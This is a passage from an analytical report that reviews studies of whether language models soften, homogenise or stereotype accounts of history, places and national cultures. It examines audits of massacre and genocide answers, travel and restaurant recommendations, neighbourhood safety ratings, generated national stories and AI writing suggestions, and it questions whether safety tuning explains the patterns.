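The study cannot show that safety tuning causes the softening it found, because it tested five finished assistants and no base model. Comparing the five models' results does not help much either. Mistral-7B had the highest rate, but it is also the smallest model whose size is public, with 7 billion parameters against 32 billion for the Qwen and DeepSeek models (OpenAI and xAI do not disclose theirs). A small model stores fewer facts, and if it lacks information about who ordered a massacre, its account will be vague. Size cannot be the whole explanation, since the Qwen and DeepSeek models are equally large and their rates differ by more than seven percentage points. But those two models also differ in their training data and in every later stage of training, so the gap between them cannot isolate the effect of safety tuning.

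Only 11.4 per cent of answers about Germany were non-factual, compared with 12.2 per cent for Russia and the Soviet Union, 17.8 per cent for China and 38.4 per cent for Guinea. If safety tuning made models avoid the gravest subjects, Germany should have had one of the highest rates, because its 75 entries include the Holocaust. Iran had the highest rate, 52.7 per cent, but this was based on a single event. Guinea's rate is more reliable because it covers 50 events.

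Ortu and colleagues suggest that models do better where scholars agree and plenty of good material exists in English. Developers may also have trained their models specifically to state the facts of the Holocaust, in which case safety tuning would have made the German answers franker. Neither explanation supports the idea that safety tuning softens accounts of the worst events most.

An audit of genocide denial also found that models made more errors where training text is scarce. *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial* (Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on the Holocaust, the Soviet famine in Ukraine known as the Holodomor, the Cambodian genocide and the genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda. Experts wrote nine yes-or-no questions about each, most based on deniers' claims, and put them to the models in English and one other relevant language. Of 370 answers, 37 were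 wrong. Twenty of the errors concerned Cambodia, five the Holocaust and two the Holodomor.

Eighteen of those 20 errors were among the 55 answers to questions in Khmer, the language of Cambodia, an error rate of about a third. The other two were among the 45 answers to questions in English. Ulloa and colleagues cite an estimate that Khmer makes up 0.12 per cent of the text on the web and English 20 per cent. At least six of the Khmer errors came from one model, Mixtral, which often could not handle the language at all and answered one question with "Angkor Wat".

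Each model had the same tuning in both languages, so a general habit of softening should have appeared in English too. Safety examples are probably also scarcer in Khmer, but then the models made more errors where they had less safety training. The errors were also far from bland. Some answers repeated claims that circulate in Cambodian politics, blaming the Vietnamese for the genocide or describing the Khmer Rouge as patriots who had made minor mistakes. However, a yes-or-no test can miss softening, because a model can correctly answer that the killings were genocide and still write a soft account of them.

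One audit may have found softening in models that had no safety tuning. In *An Investigation into Value Misalignment in LLM-Generated Texts for Cultural Heritage*, Bu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked five small open models 1,066 questions about heritage. GPT-4o and a team of heritage professionals then checked the answers for faults. One question was why the Benin Bronzes, from the Kingdom of Benin in West Africa, are in an American museum. One model's answer was that the museum had purchased them, and it played down the fact that British forces had looted them in a colonial war.

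This is sanitisation in the plainest sense, because the answer reports a purchase that may well have happened and omits the theft, which is what matters. However, all five model files that Bu and colleagues link to are base models. This doesn't prove that they ran those versions, since researchers sometimes cite a base model when they have used the assistant built from it. If they did run them, the answer about the Bronzes came from a model that had never been made into an assistant, and safety tuning cannot have caused the omission. A model could instead learn to leave out the theft from museum catalogues, which often record how an object was bought but not how it was first taken.

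Bu and colleagues found faults in over 65 per cent of the answers, but that figure covers eight kinds of fault, including wrong dates, misread symbols, gaps in knowledge and vague replies, so it does not measure how often the answers were sanitised. They had also limited the answers to 70 words. Some of the faulty answers simplified history without making it more pleasant. One model, for example, stated as fact that the Erlitou site in China belonged to the Xia dynasty, which archaeologists still dispute.

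Bu and colleagues' standard of fairness also conflicts with that of Ortu and colleagues. Bu and colleagues marked a model down for calling the removal of a Confederate general's statue a step towards racial justice without mentioning the view that such statues are part of Southern heritage. Ortu and colleagues mark answers down for treating two accounts of a documented fact as equally valid. The statue case concerns a judgement rather than a fact, but a model trained to meet the first standard might well fail the second more often.

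### Accurate accounts with different framings

The Benin answer could pass a simple accuracy check, and so could many softened accounts of colonial rule. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write encyclopedia articles from memory on Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the American civil rights movement and ancient Babylon. They instructed each model to write as a neutral scientific, left-leaning or conservative author, which produced about 27,000 articles. A program then counted politically loaded words in a sample of the articles.

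In the articles on Dutch colonisation, the left-leaning versions used words such as "exploitation", "plunder" and "dispossession" 5.6 more times per thousand words or word pieces than the conservative versions did. The conservative versions used more of the language of development. In the articles on Babylon, which has no obvious modern partisans, the political differences were mostly absent.

Accuracy hardly changed, with precision never differing by more than 3.6 percentage points between two political versions from the same model on the same topic. Saeed and Razniewski defined precision as the number of claims that the evidence supports divided by the number that it either supports or refutes. An article about Java that describes the railways but omits forced labour does not score lower for the omission, because precision counts only the claims an article makes. A model can therefore score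 highly for factual accuracy and still sanitise history.

*Same question, different history* (2026) examined disputes over who invented various technologies and found that models tend to give the national account associated with the language of the question. A class in Lisbon, for example, may hear about the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont only if it asks in Portuguese. This counts against the idea that assistants tell everyone the same history. Models varied widely in how strongly they showed this tendency. The paper concludes that the tendency results from design and could be changed, but it does not trace the variation between models to safety tuning.

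Assistants can also condemn too readily. In September 2023, *High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) put 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, each in English, Ukrainian and Russian. It compared the 666 answers with accounts based on historians' work. Even the best combination of chatbot and language was fully accurate only about half the time. These systems are long out of date, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest.

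The style of the answers is more relevant to this report. More than half of ChatGPT's replies in English and in Russian contained moralising statements, such as that the Holocaust was one of the most horrible tragedies in human history. In all three languages, Bard called various atrocities "dark chapters" and often ended by saying that the event should be remembered so that nothing similar would happen again.

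Strong condemnation is the opposite of euphemism, but a stock ending still makes accounts of very different massacres alike, which is close to Schickel's complaint about Disney. A closing lesson can also console the reader, much as the American Adventure does. Bard's moralising was also inconsistent across languages. It moralised in over 80 per cent of its English answers about specific massacres of Poles, but about a quarter as often when asked the same questions in Russian.

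Some of the answers softened the past. ChatGPT sometimes emphasised that most Ukrainians had not collaborated with the Nazis and had helped the victims. In Ukrainian, Bard made two false claims that flatter the likely reader. It said that the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera, who worked with the Nazis for a time, had personally rejected their ideas, and that Ukrainians had taken part in killing Jews only once, in the Lviv pogrom of 1941.

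Makhortykh and colleagues suggest two sources for the moralising: the journalism and teaching materials in the training data, and safety tuning. Their results are weak evidence that the data is not the only source. Bing Chat ran on a model from the same GPT family as ChatGPT, yet only 20 to 25 per cent of its answers moralised. The two products used different versions of the model, and Microsoft had made its own changes, so some decision after the first stage of training probably mattered, though it is not known which.

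If assistants sanitised history as Disney did, their accounts of political conflict should make protest look less justified or less important. Disney's The American Adventure left out labour unions and the campus protests of the 1960s. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) happened to study one example of each. They gave 1,912 Americans summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and of the student protests of 1968 that led to departments of Ethnic Studies. Participants read either text from Wikipedia or summaries by GPT-4o, then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

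On a scale from 1, extremely conservative, to 5, extremely liberal, readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of GPT-4o's ordinary summaries averaged 3.57. The difference is statistically significant but small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. When the researchers gave the summaries a liberal slant, the average was 3.67, so the ordinary summaries had about half the effect of the slanted ones. GPT-4o also tended to frame similar events in a liberal way, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans.

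A summary with a liberal framing could still be sanitised if it won sympathy for the strikers by leaving out what they did wrong. The experiment also compared GPT-4o with Wikipedia, which may be franker or blander than the textbooks from which most people learn about strikes. Still, these GPT-4o summaries left readers slightly more favourable to strikes and to teaching for social justice than Wikipedia did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that assistants remove conflict from American history.

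## Comparisons with what people write about places

A description of an ordinary street can't be checked against a historical record. To judge whether models make places sound too pleasant or too alike, researchers need people's writing about the same places. *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses writing from Geograph Britain and Ireland, a volunteer project that aims to collect photographs and information for every square kilometre of Great Britain and Ireland.

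The researchers took 1,000 Geograph photographs with captions that describe the visible scene, and had three assistant models describe the same photographs. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers measured tone with a sentiment program that subtracts the probability that a text is negative from the probability that it is positive, giving a score between −1 and 1. They measured variety by the average distance of a group of texts' embeddings from the group's centre, and by the share of word pairs that were distinct.

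| Measure | Volunteers' captions | Models' descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 0.387 | 0.823 to 0.975 |
| Distance from the centre of the group | 0.734 | 0.391 to 0.418 |
| Share of distinct word pairs | 0.686 | 0.337 to 0.392 |

Because the two probabilities add up to 1, a tone of 0.387 means the program gave the average caption a 69 per cent chance of being positive. It gave the models' descriptions between 91 and 99 per cent. The descriptions also resembled one another much more than the captions did. Zhao and colleagues told the models to write as a person from the United Kingdom, but this brought the descriptions only 0.005 to 0.016 closer in meaning to the captions, leaving them about 0.52 away.

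### Captions and descriptions are different tasks

Geograph's volunteers choose what to write about and how much, while the models had to write one paragraph of 55 to 75 words on "the most salient visible features and the overall character of the place". They were also instructed not to identify the exact location or "speculate about hidden social facts".

Suppose a volunteer captions a photograph "Former chapel in Bethesda Street, closed in 1968 and now a carpet warehouse". A model describing the same photograph may not name the street and cannot see when the chapel closed. It might describe a handsome stone building with arched windows on a quiet road. This description is more cheerful than the caption and more like the model's descriptions of other stone buildings, but much of the difference is due to the task.

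The measured gap in variety is therefore probably larger than the real one. Names and dates make the captions' embeddings less similar. The researchers also set the models to choose the most probable wording at each step, which removes some variety. If the captions are shorter than the descriptions, their length also raises the volunteers' share of distinct word pairs. Finally, many volunteers wrote the captions, while a single model wrote each set of descriptions. This last difference is partly realistic, though, because a travel site that replaced its contributors with GPT-5.2 would also replace many authors with one.

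The tone scores have other problems. The program has no neutral category, so it must place a flat caption such as "Bus stop near the church" somewhere between positive and negative. Asking for a description of a place's character also invites more praise than asking for a caption. The models had instructions to leave out hidden social facts, so omitting a closed mill or a poor housing estate is not evidence of sanitisation.

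Comparisons within one genre avoid most of these difficulties. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) found that AI-written reviews were slightly more positive than people's reviews, less often negative, and narrower in vocabulary and emotion. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Markowitz and colleagues, in which AI-written hotel reviews had a more positive tone than real ones. So the models' more positive tone is not just a product of the Geograph comparison. But if the difference is slight when people and models write the same kind of text, much of the very large gap in tone between captions and descriptions is probably due to the task.

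In *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*, Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025) compared models with people using images and almost no writing. They showed four models street photographs from 56 cities and asked whether each place looked safe or unsafe. Volunteers had already judged the same photographs for a project called Place Pulse, and by their judgements 51.0 per cent of the scenes were unsafe. GPT-5.1 called only 18.7 per cent unsafe, and the other three models between 5.5 and 24.9 per cent. When all four made the same mistake, they had nearly always called an unsafe scene safe.

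The models ranked the cities in roughly the same order as the volunteers did, but understated the differences between cities. When the volunteers' share of unsafe scenes was 10 percentage points higher in one city than another, GPT-5.1's was only about 5 points higher.

This is close to the pleasant sameness that critics expect, but the size of the gap depends partly on where Beneduce and colleagues set the cut-off for "unsafe". They had to choose one because Place Pulse volunteers compared pairs of photographs, which produces a ranking of scenes but doesn't classify each one as safe or unsafe. Most of the volunteers also lived in richer countries, and they may have judged unfamiliar streets harshly.

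GPT-5.1 called 46.5 per cent of the scenes unsafe when told to judge as a woman, compared with 24.5 per cent when told to judge as a man. Where the two answers differed, the models' reasons under the female prompt more often included isolation, poor lighting and the absence of pedestrians. The models can evidently detect these signs of danger, but they give them less weight in their ordinary answers.

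The evidence that models are too positive about places therefore holds despite the objections to the captions, though the size of the bias is uncertain. Its cause is unknown because neither Zhao and colleagues nor Beneduce and colleagues tested a base model.

### The neutral answer is closest to a Western one

Another of Zhao and colleagues' findings does not depend on the captions. They collected 3,000 street scenes from 20 regions and had each model describe every scene eight times, once with a neutral prompt and once as a person from each of seven larger regions. This produced 72,000 descriptions in the same genre and with the same length limit.

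Judged by similarity in meaning, the models have a cultural default. On average, their neutral description was closest to the one they wrote as a person from Europe and Northern America, at a distance of 0.134, compared with an average of 0.174 for the other six regions. That region was closest in all three models, and the pattern reappeared in a smaller test that included open models.

Role-play might explain some of the result. A model writing as someone from southern Asia may add a comparison with a bazaar at home, which moves the text away from the neutral version, but add nothing when writing as a European. But a model that does this still treats the European view as the one that needs no explanation.

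Oceania fits the pattern less well. Although it includes Australia and New Zealand, it was one of the two most distant regions, at 0.180. Perhaps the label "Oceania" led the models to write as Pacific Islanders. When the researchers used narrower regions and asked for numerical ratings of qualities such as safety and wealth, Australia and New Zealand were among the regions closest to the neutral answer.

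The effect is also modest. Changing the supposed region shifted a description by an average of 0.13 to 0.18. Models' descriptions differed from volunteers' captions of the same British scenes by far more, 0.52, though the difference in task accounts for some of that gap.

Role-play also did not reproduce the disagreements among people. Men and women, young and old people, and people in different countries sometimes differ over which of two streets looks safer or more beautiful. Zhao and colleagues compared the models' choices for each group with data from an earlier survey. The models chose the same street for every group in 81.7 per cent of cases and reproduced the human pattern in only 2.2 per cent.

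The models' tone also varied with the region photographed. Under the neutral prompt, scenes from Australia and New Zealand had the highest average score, 0.968, and scenes from the Caribbean had the lowest, 0.772. Nine of the ten lowest-scoring regions were in the Global South, defined here as everywhere outside Europe, Northern America, Australia and New Zealand. But Middle Africa scored almost exactly the same as Western Europe. Adjusting for the type of scene raised Western Africa's score from 0.798 to 0.848, so some of the variation reflects what the streets look like. Even the Caribbean's score is about twice that of the British captions.

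### Cities described from their names

The prompts did not name the places in these photographs. Qadri and colleagues gave a model only the name of a city and got a less cheerful result. Their 2,500 descriptions came from PaLM, a Google model that is now several generations old, and raters marked the themes in December 2022.

The raters found culture in 21.4 per cent of PaLM's descriptions of African cities and economy in 20.0 per cent. One of the five prompts explicitly asked for a few paragraphs about the city's culture, and it produced a fifth of the descriptions. A model that mentioned culture only when asked would therefore score about 20 per cent, close to PaLM's figure for Africa. Eight of the ten cities with the highest scores for culture were in the West, while nine of the ten with the lowest were in Africa and Asia.

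Qadri and colleagues borrow the novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's phrase "single story" for this kind of account. Europe's single story is a pleasant one about museums and famous buildings, while other places get an unpleasant one. PaLM described Riyadh as a beautiful city that "suffers from oppressive laws enforced by the religious police". The description of Mogadishu that went straight to the civil war is another example. It simplifies the city without sanitising it, whereas a Disneyfied description would have left out the war.

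Safety tuning is unlikely to have caused these descriptions, because Qadri and colleagues describe PaLM as a pre-trained model, meaning a base model. Their appendix shows that their measures against stereotypes consisted only of a prompt, which PaLM was given when it wrote about Riyadh's religious police. The prompt introduced an assistant that was "respectful, polite and inclusive", followed by a sample conversation in which the assistant declined to compare two American presidents and completed "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "doctor".

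The study shows that one-sided accounts of cities can appear in an untuned model. It cannot show how safety tuning would have changed the descriptions, because a polite prompt is a much weaker intervention than tuning.

Tuned models also attach unpleasant reputations to place names. In *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) asked seven of them, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4, to rate from 1 to 10 how safe it is to walk alone at night in 186 neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. The ratings partly followed recorded crime. But in Los Angeles, all seven models also gave lower ratings to neighbourhoods with more Hispanic residents, even after controlling for crime and income. If two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate and income but one is 11 per cent Hispanic and the other 78 per cent, GPT-4o-mini rates the more Hispanic one 1.14 points lower. In Chicago, the crime rate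 and the share of Black residents rise together too closely for the researchers to separate their effects.

GPT-4o-mini was responding to the neighbourhood names themselves. The researchers placed each neighbourhood in the wrong city in their prompts, asking for example about "the Englewood neighborhood of Los Angeles" when Englewood is in Chicago. The model rated the neighbourhoods in nearly the same order as before. Stating the real crime level in the prompt also did not remove the penalty.

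These results are compatible with Beneduce and colleagues' findings, because a model can describe cities in general too calmly and still describe some neighbourhoods more harshly than others. But the results count against the idea that safety tuning removes whatever is unpleasant. The models rarely avoided the question, and the unpleasant association that remained was an ethnic stereotype, which developers have particular reason to remove.

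Similar rankings appear on a global scale. Kerche, Zook and Graham, in *The silicon gaze*, asked GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million questions that each made it choose between two places, such as whether Germany or Brazil has smarter people. Richer and better-documented regions repeatedly did well, according to the University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026). The model had to name one place and could not qualify its answer, so the results reflect its associations rather than what it would tell an ordinary user. Kerche and colleagues trace the pattern to uneven data and design choices. Gao and Thebault-Spieker (2026), in *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?*, found a similar gap within countries, where models described rural areas in less depth than cities.

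Naming the city shown in a photograph can make a model's judgements more or less positive, depending on the model. In *UrbanFeel* (2025), a test of how models judge city scenes, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL generally made fewer positive judgements when the prompt named the city, while LLaVA-1.6 and DeepSeek-VL2 made more in most cities. GPT-4o also rated scenes as less wealthy when the prompt placed them in Paris or Milan, perhaps because ordinary streets look modest compared with those cities' reputations.

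### Places that travel advice leaves out

Requests for travel advice show which cities a model mentions when the user hasn't named one. Qadri and colleagues gave PaLM 2 seven requests for a city to visit, each naming an interest such as art, history or museums. They collected ten answers to each request in each of four settings, including a chatbot and a tutor, for a total of 280 answers.

London was the only Northern European city mentioned, and Paris made up 94 per cent of the mentions in Western Europe. No answer named a city in Central, Western or Eastern Africa. Northern Africa appeared in 2.9 per cent of the answers and Southern Africa in 4.3 per cent, always represented by Cape Town. The answers often tied places outside the West to one purpose. South Asian cities came up mainly for people who wanted a spiritual journey, and African cities for those who wanted "authentic places".

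The study did not compare these answers with human advice. Many travel writers would also recommend Paris to a reader who likes art and asks for one city. The study also used seven requests, each repeated forty times, so the answers could vary little.

It also provides little evidence about safety tuning. Google's default safety filters were on throughout, so there was no unfiltered version to compare. Only one of the four settings, the informational chatbot, used the polite prompt from the PaLM study. The regional pattern was broadly similar in all four, so that prompt probably did not cause it.

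Later studies suggest that the preference for rich countries has persisted. *Richer Output for Richer Countries* (2024) found that models' travel recommendations mirrored existing economic inequalities. For the master's thesis *Understanding How AI Chatbots Act as Gatekeepers When Recommending Destinations* (2026), Carmack put 15 travel prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini three times each. High-income countries made up 88.9 per cent of the recommended destinations, with Japan, New Zealand, Italy, Portugal and Iceland especially common. Of the 135 answers, 95.6 per cent presented destinations in terms of culture or history and 84.4 per cent in terms of relaxation or escape. Only 7.4 per cent gave a budget estimate, and 0.7 per cent mentioned visa requirements. Carmack calls the chatbots "promotional gatekeepers". Leaving out visas makes the answers resemble a tourist board's account, although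 it is not quite sanitisation.

Andreev, Kosmas and colleagues (2025), in *Destination (Un)Known*, found more variety in the destinations, perhaps because they asked on behalf of 216 imaginary travellers with different nationalities, ages, genders and interests. Half the cities ChatGPT recommended, and 57.9 per cent of DeepSeek's, were not on a list of the world's top 100 city destinations. The less mainstream choices the researchers mention include Reykjavik, Cape Town and Tuscany, which are still well known. African countries were no longer nearly absent, as ChatGPT often suggested Morocco for cultural heritage and DeepSeek often suggested Kenya for sun and sea.

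The models' language varied less than the destinations they recommended. From a list of 150 promotional clichés, ChatGPT used an average of 0.86 per recommendation and DeepSeek 0.89. ChatGPT used "paradise" most often, while DeepSeek used "breathtaking" 268 times. Ten phrases made up more than half of each model's clichés. This resembles Schickel's complaint about Disney more closely than anything in the historical studies, because the models apply the same few words to very different places. But brochures often call places paradise too, and Andreev and colleagues did not count the clichés in human travel writing.

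Models from 2026 still leave places out, at least when asked for restaurants. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) sent nearly a million requests to five models, asking for restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of five American cities on behalf of 320 imaginary users. On average, a model never mentioned 94.2 per cent of the restaurants in a neighbourhood. This share fell from 97.7 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 91.1 per cent for the newer GPT-6 Luna, and giving GPT-6 Luna access to web search did not reduce it further.

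No short answer can include every restaurant, and a model cannot recommend one it has no information about. Chen and colleagues therefore gave the models 100 real restaurants from each neighbourhood and told them to pick ten. Over 320 users, picking at random would almost certainly have included every restaurant at least once, but the models never chose 41.5 per cent of them. People do not choose at random either. The share never chosen was higher in neighbourhoods with fewer online reviews, which fits an explanation based on training data better than one based on safety tuning.

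However, when Chen and colleagues simulated diners widely following the models' recommendations, customers shifted away from chains and fast-food restaurants and towards independent ones. Ritzer's McDonaldization would suggest a shift towards the most standardised places instead.

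## Stories and essays about national cultures

Stories are a better test than holiday recommendations of whether models apply one pattern to every culture, because they leave much more room for invention. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, collected 11,800 stories from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with 50 for each of 236 countries and territories. The prompt for Norway was "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", and only the nationality changed for other countries. They included the word "potential" because in early tests without it the model had often summarised existing novels.

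They counted the most common words for each country, ran a sentiment program on short summaries of the stories, and charted the phrases in which words such as "stand" and "fight" appeared. Their main finding, that nearly all the stories share one plot, is a literary scholar's judgement from reading a sample, not a count. Rettberg read the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely and sampled those of many other countries. The content began to repeat after about ten stories from each country.

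In that plot, the protagonist lives in a small town or village, or returns to one from the city. The people there have lost touch with their traditions, or a drought or a property developer threatens the place. The protagonist organises a festival or another community event, everyone rediscovers their heritage, and the town revives. In a story for Ghana, the young people are absorbed in their smartphones until the protagonist teaches them the traditional dances. In the Norwegian stories, a woman called Freya, Astrid or Ingrid often meets a forest spirit, who warns her that the village and nature are out of balance. The titles of 23 of the 50 American stories begin with "The Last Train", and 20 of the 50 Norwegian stories are called "The Whispering Pines". Romance is almost absent, and the most common word in the whole collection is "heart".

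The stories resemble World Showcase at Epcot, which puts local decoration on a standard format. Their decoration also reflects an outsider's view. Rettberg and Wigers point out that few Norwegians today are called Freya and that deep pine forests seldom grow beside fjords. The shared plot also displaces a local one. In the best-known Norwegian folk tales, Askeladden, the Ash Lad, leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins a princess and half a kingdom, and never thinks of going back.

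Askeladden's adventures are more like a Disney film than the festivals in GPT-4o mini's stories are. Rettberg and Wigers instead compare the American stories with the Hallmark channel's television romances. They cite a New York Times analysis of 424 of these romances, in which 40 per cent had a heroine returning to the small town where she grew up. So GPT-4o mini's stories, like Disney's films, add local scenery to a standard structure, but that structure probably has other sources.

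### Palestinian and Israeli stories

Rettberg and Wigers also conclude that the model sanitised real conflicts. Their best evidence is the difference between the Palestinian and Israeli stories. In one Palestinian story, soldiers with raised batons surround a group of young men near an olive grove. In another, soldiers drive villagers into a refugee camp. But in the camp the villagers paint murals and hold vigils, supporters protest around the world, and a peace agreement lets everyone go home. The characters "stand together" and "stand firm", and words such as "gun" and "kill" do not appear.

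War is further away in the Israeli stories. The opponents are masked people who want to destroy an artwork about peace, or a developer who wants to replace an olive grove with hotels. Most of the protagonists have one Jewish and one Arab parent or befriend an Arab neighbour, and they win over hostile locals with a festival, a shared artwork or stories about their heritage.

It is suspicious that a hundred stories include so little violence, because a hundred human authors would probably have included more. A single short story need not mention a war, and many Israeli and Palestinian authors write about other things. Rettberg and Wigers did not collect human-written stories for comparison.

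They attribute the blandness partly to developers filtering the training data and partly to later training against harmful output. This is plausible, since models learn to avoid subjects that novelists need, such as extremism, hate and self-harm. However, the OpenAI document they cite for the model's refusals is about the company's "o-series" reasoning models. Despite its name, GPT-4o mini is not one of them, so the document is not evidence of how OpenAI trained it. They also had no untuned version of the model for comparison.

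### The prompt, the model and later tests

The short prompt probably explains part of the result. It specified only a nationality, and a writer asked for a Norwegian story with no other details may reasonably make Norwegian heritage the subject. Rettberg and Wigers raise this possibility. They also generated 50 stories with no nationality, which could help to settle the question, but their article does not analyse the plots of those stories. The word "potential" in the prompt also affected the language of the stories. When they later tried dropping it, the model usually wrote in the country's own language, and those stories might have had different plots.

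Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, estimated how much more alike stories are when they answer the same prompt. The study compared 51,240 stories by five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 213 features of plot, character, chronology and so on. Stories by two different models differed about 41 per cent less when the models received the same prompt than when they received different prompts on similar subjects. Payam warns against treating this figure as a measure of a tendency the models have regardless of the prompt. Rettberg and Wigers's stories all answer one prompt with a single word changed, so they were bound to have much in common.

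Comparisons with human writers suggest that the prompt does not fully explain the sameness. *StoryScope* (2026), which produced the stories that Payam used, found that AI stories spell out their themes more, have tidier chains of cause and effect and follow chronological order more strictly than human stories, which vary more in structure. But its prompts were derived from the human stories, so the human writers had not been responding to them. Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, avoided this problem by using a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts. Stories by ten models were consistently more similar to each other than the human stories were. The most advanced models in particular converged on a generic narrative, so the sameness is not limited to small models. Neither telling the models what to avoid nor adjusting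 the randomness of their word choices solved this.

Unlike those two studies, Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026) varied the nationality in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, which came closest to repeating Rettberg and Wigers's experiment. They had five models, including GPT-4o mini, write children's stories on 125 topics for 193 nationalities, with about 120,000 stories per model. They then trained a program to identify the nationality from the text. On GPT-4o mini's stories, it scored 0.97 out of 1. They removed the words most strongly associated with each nationality, such as names, foods and sports, until the program could only guess. This meant removing 11 per cent of the vocabulary for GPT-4o mini and between 9 and 17 per cent for the other models.

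With the national words removed, the remaining text was often formulaic. The words "there lived a young boy named", followed by a gap, appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities. Without those national words, GPT-4o mini's stories for different nationalities were about 83 to 86 per cent as similar to one another as its stories for a single nationality were.

These results fit the idea of a common structure with local decoration, but they are weaker evidence for it than they appear. The program learned from complete stories, so it may have relied on names and foods as the easiest clues, and would then fail without them even if the plots differed. The similarity measures compare runs of words rather than events, and the overlap was small in absolute terms, with two of GPT-4o mini's stories on the same topic sharing only about 2 per cent of their four-word sequences. All five models were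 old or small by 2026 standards, and children's stories may be more alike than other fiction.

For 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, the stereotypes among the removed words were offensive on average, according to ratings from an earlier survey. If safety tuning was meant to make these stories inoffensive, it did not fully succeed.

Some models favour a plot centred on conflict rather than the peaceful village plot. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) found that popular Chinese models also write novels with very similar plots, but in these a hero sets out, conquers the enemy and triumphs. The request for a novel may have encouraged this plot, or the models may have learned it from Chinese popular fiction. Models can therefore write uniform stories without removing conflict from them.

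Asking for a specific Indian tradition, rather than just "an Indian story", does produce some real differences. Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, had Claude Sonnet and Gemini write 54 short texts in three traditions: the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales. With both models, the texts for each tradition were closer in meaning to authentic examples of that tradition than to examples of the other two. Rathore still finds partial homogenisation, because the similarity between each model's average texts for any two traditions was 0.52 to 0.66, where 1 means identical in meaning. But the paper gives no such figure for the authentic texts, and averaging many texts tends to raise this kind of score, so it is hard to say whether 0.66 is high.

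Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main reason that models write generic stories about India. For *TALES* (2025), 108 annotators from 71 Indian regions checked stories by six models. Rathore reports that they found at least one misrepresentation in 88 per cent of the stories, often about social customs or food. Yet when the researchers turned the errors into direct questions, the models answered with surprising accuracy. Hejazi and colleagues found the same gap between knowledge and writing in ChatGPT's invented truck drivers.

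### How a default reaches people's own writing

Many people now write with suggestions from a language model. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) studied how such suggestions affected the writing of 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived in their own country all their lives. Each participant wrote three short texts in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and a fourth asking their boss for two weeks' leave. For 65 of them, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time in grey type, which they could accept by pressing the tab key.

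GPT-4o was given the topic and the words typed so far, but no information about the writer, so it made default suggestions. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. Once an Indian participant had typed enough to make an Indian subject clear, the suggestions became Indian too.

Even then, the suggestions could make the description more generic. One participant without suggestions wrote about worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting the house with earthen lamps. Another, with suggestions, also mentioned lamps but filled out the essay with gifts, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth". One participant without suggestions described preparing biryani in the Malabar style, with lemon pickle and date chutney, while one with suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices". The essays written with suggestions are accurate and pleasant,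 but they could describe many other festivals and dishes, which makes them the closest example of Disneyfication in the experiment.

Agarwal and colleagues measured the change by comparing the embeddings of Indian and American essays on the same topic. The average similarity was 0.48 when nobody had suggestions and 0.54 when everybody did, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. To see how far each group moved towards the other, they also compared assisted essays from one country with unaided essays from the other. Suggestions brought Indian essays 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American essays, and American essays 0.12 standard deviations closer to unaided Indian ones.

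Part of the asymmetry may come from how much of the text the model wrote. On average, suggestions supplied 53 per cent of an Indian participant's essay and 42 per cent of an American's. Agarwal and colleagues treat the Indian participants' greater reliance on suggestions as a cultural finding rather than a flaw in the comparison, but the comparison doesn't show how much the Americans' essays would have changed if they had accepted as much suggested text.

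The statistics also overstate how certain the result is. The test of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 treats nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as separate observations, although they come from only 118 people and each essay appears in dozens of pairs. Another possible problem is that embedding cosine measures text length, as the title of *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) states, but this is less serious here because the groups wrote essays of similar length.

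A second test supports the main result. A program that guessed the writer's country from the essay was right 90.6 per cent of the time without suggestions and 83.5 per cent with them. On the emails alone, which mention no national dishes or festivals, the suggestions lowered its accuracy from 82.9 to 60 per cent. Always answering "India" would have been right about 55 per cent of the time, so the suggestions removed most of what distinguished the two groups' emails. Corrections to the Indians' grammar do not explain this, because errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

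There is less evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Three Indian participants with suggestions named sushi as their favourite food, and none without them did. Three of the 24 Indians without suggestions chose Christmas, as did 5 of the 36 with them, which is almost the same proportion. Indian public figures made up 54 per cent of choices without suggestions and 44 per cent with them, but the groups are too small for that difference to mean much.

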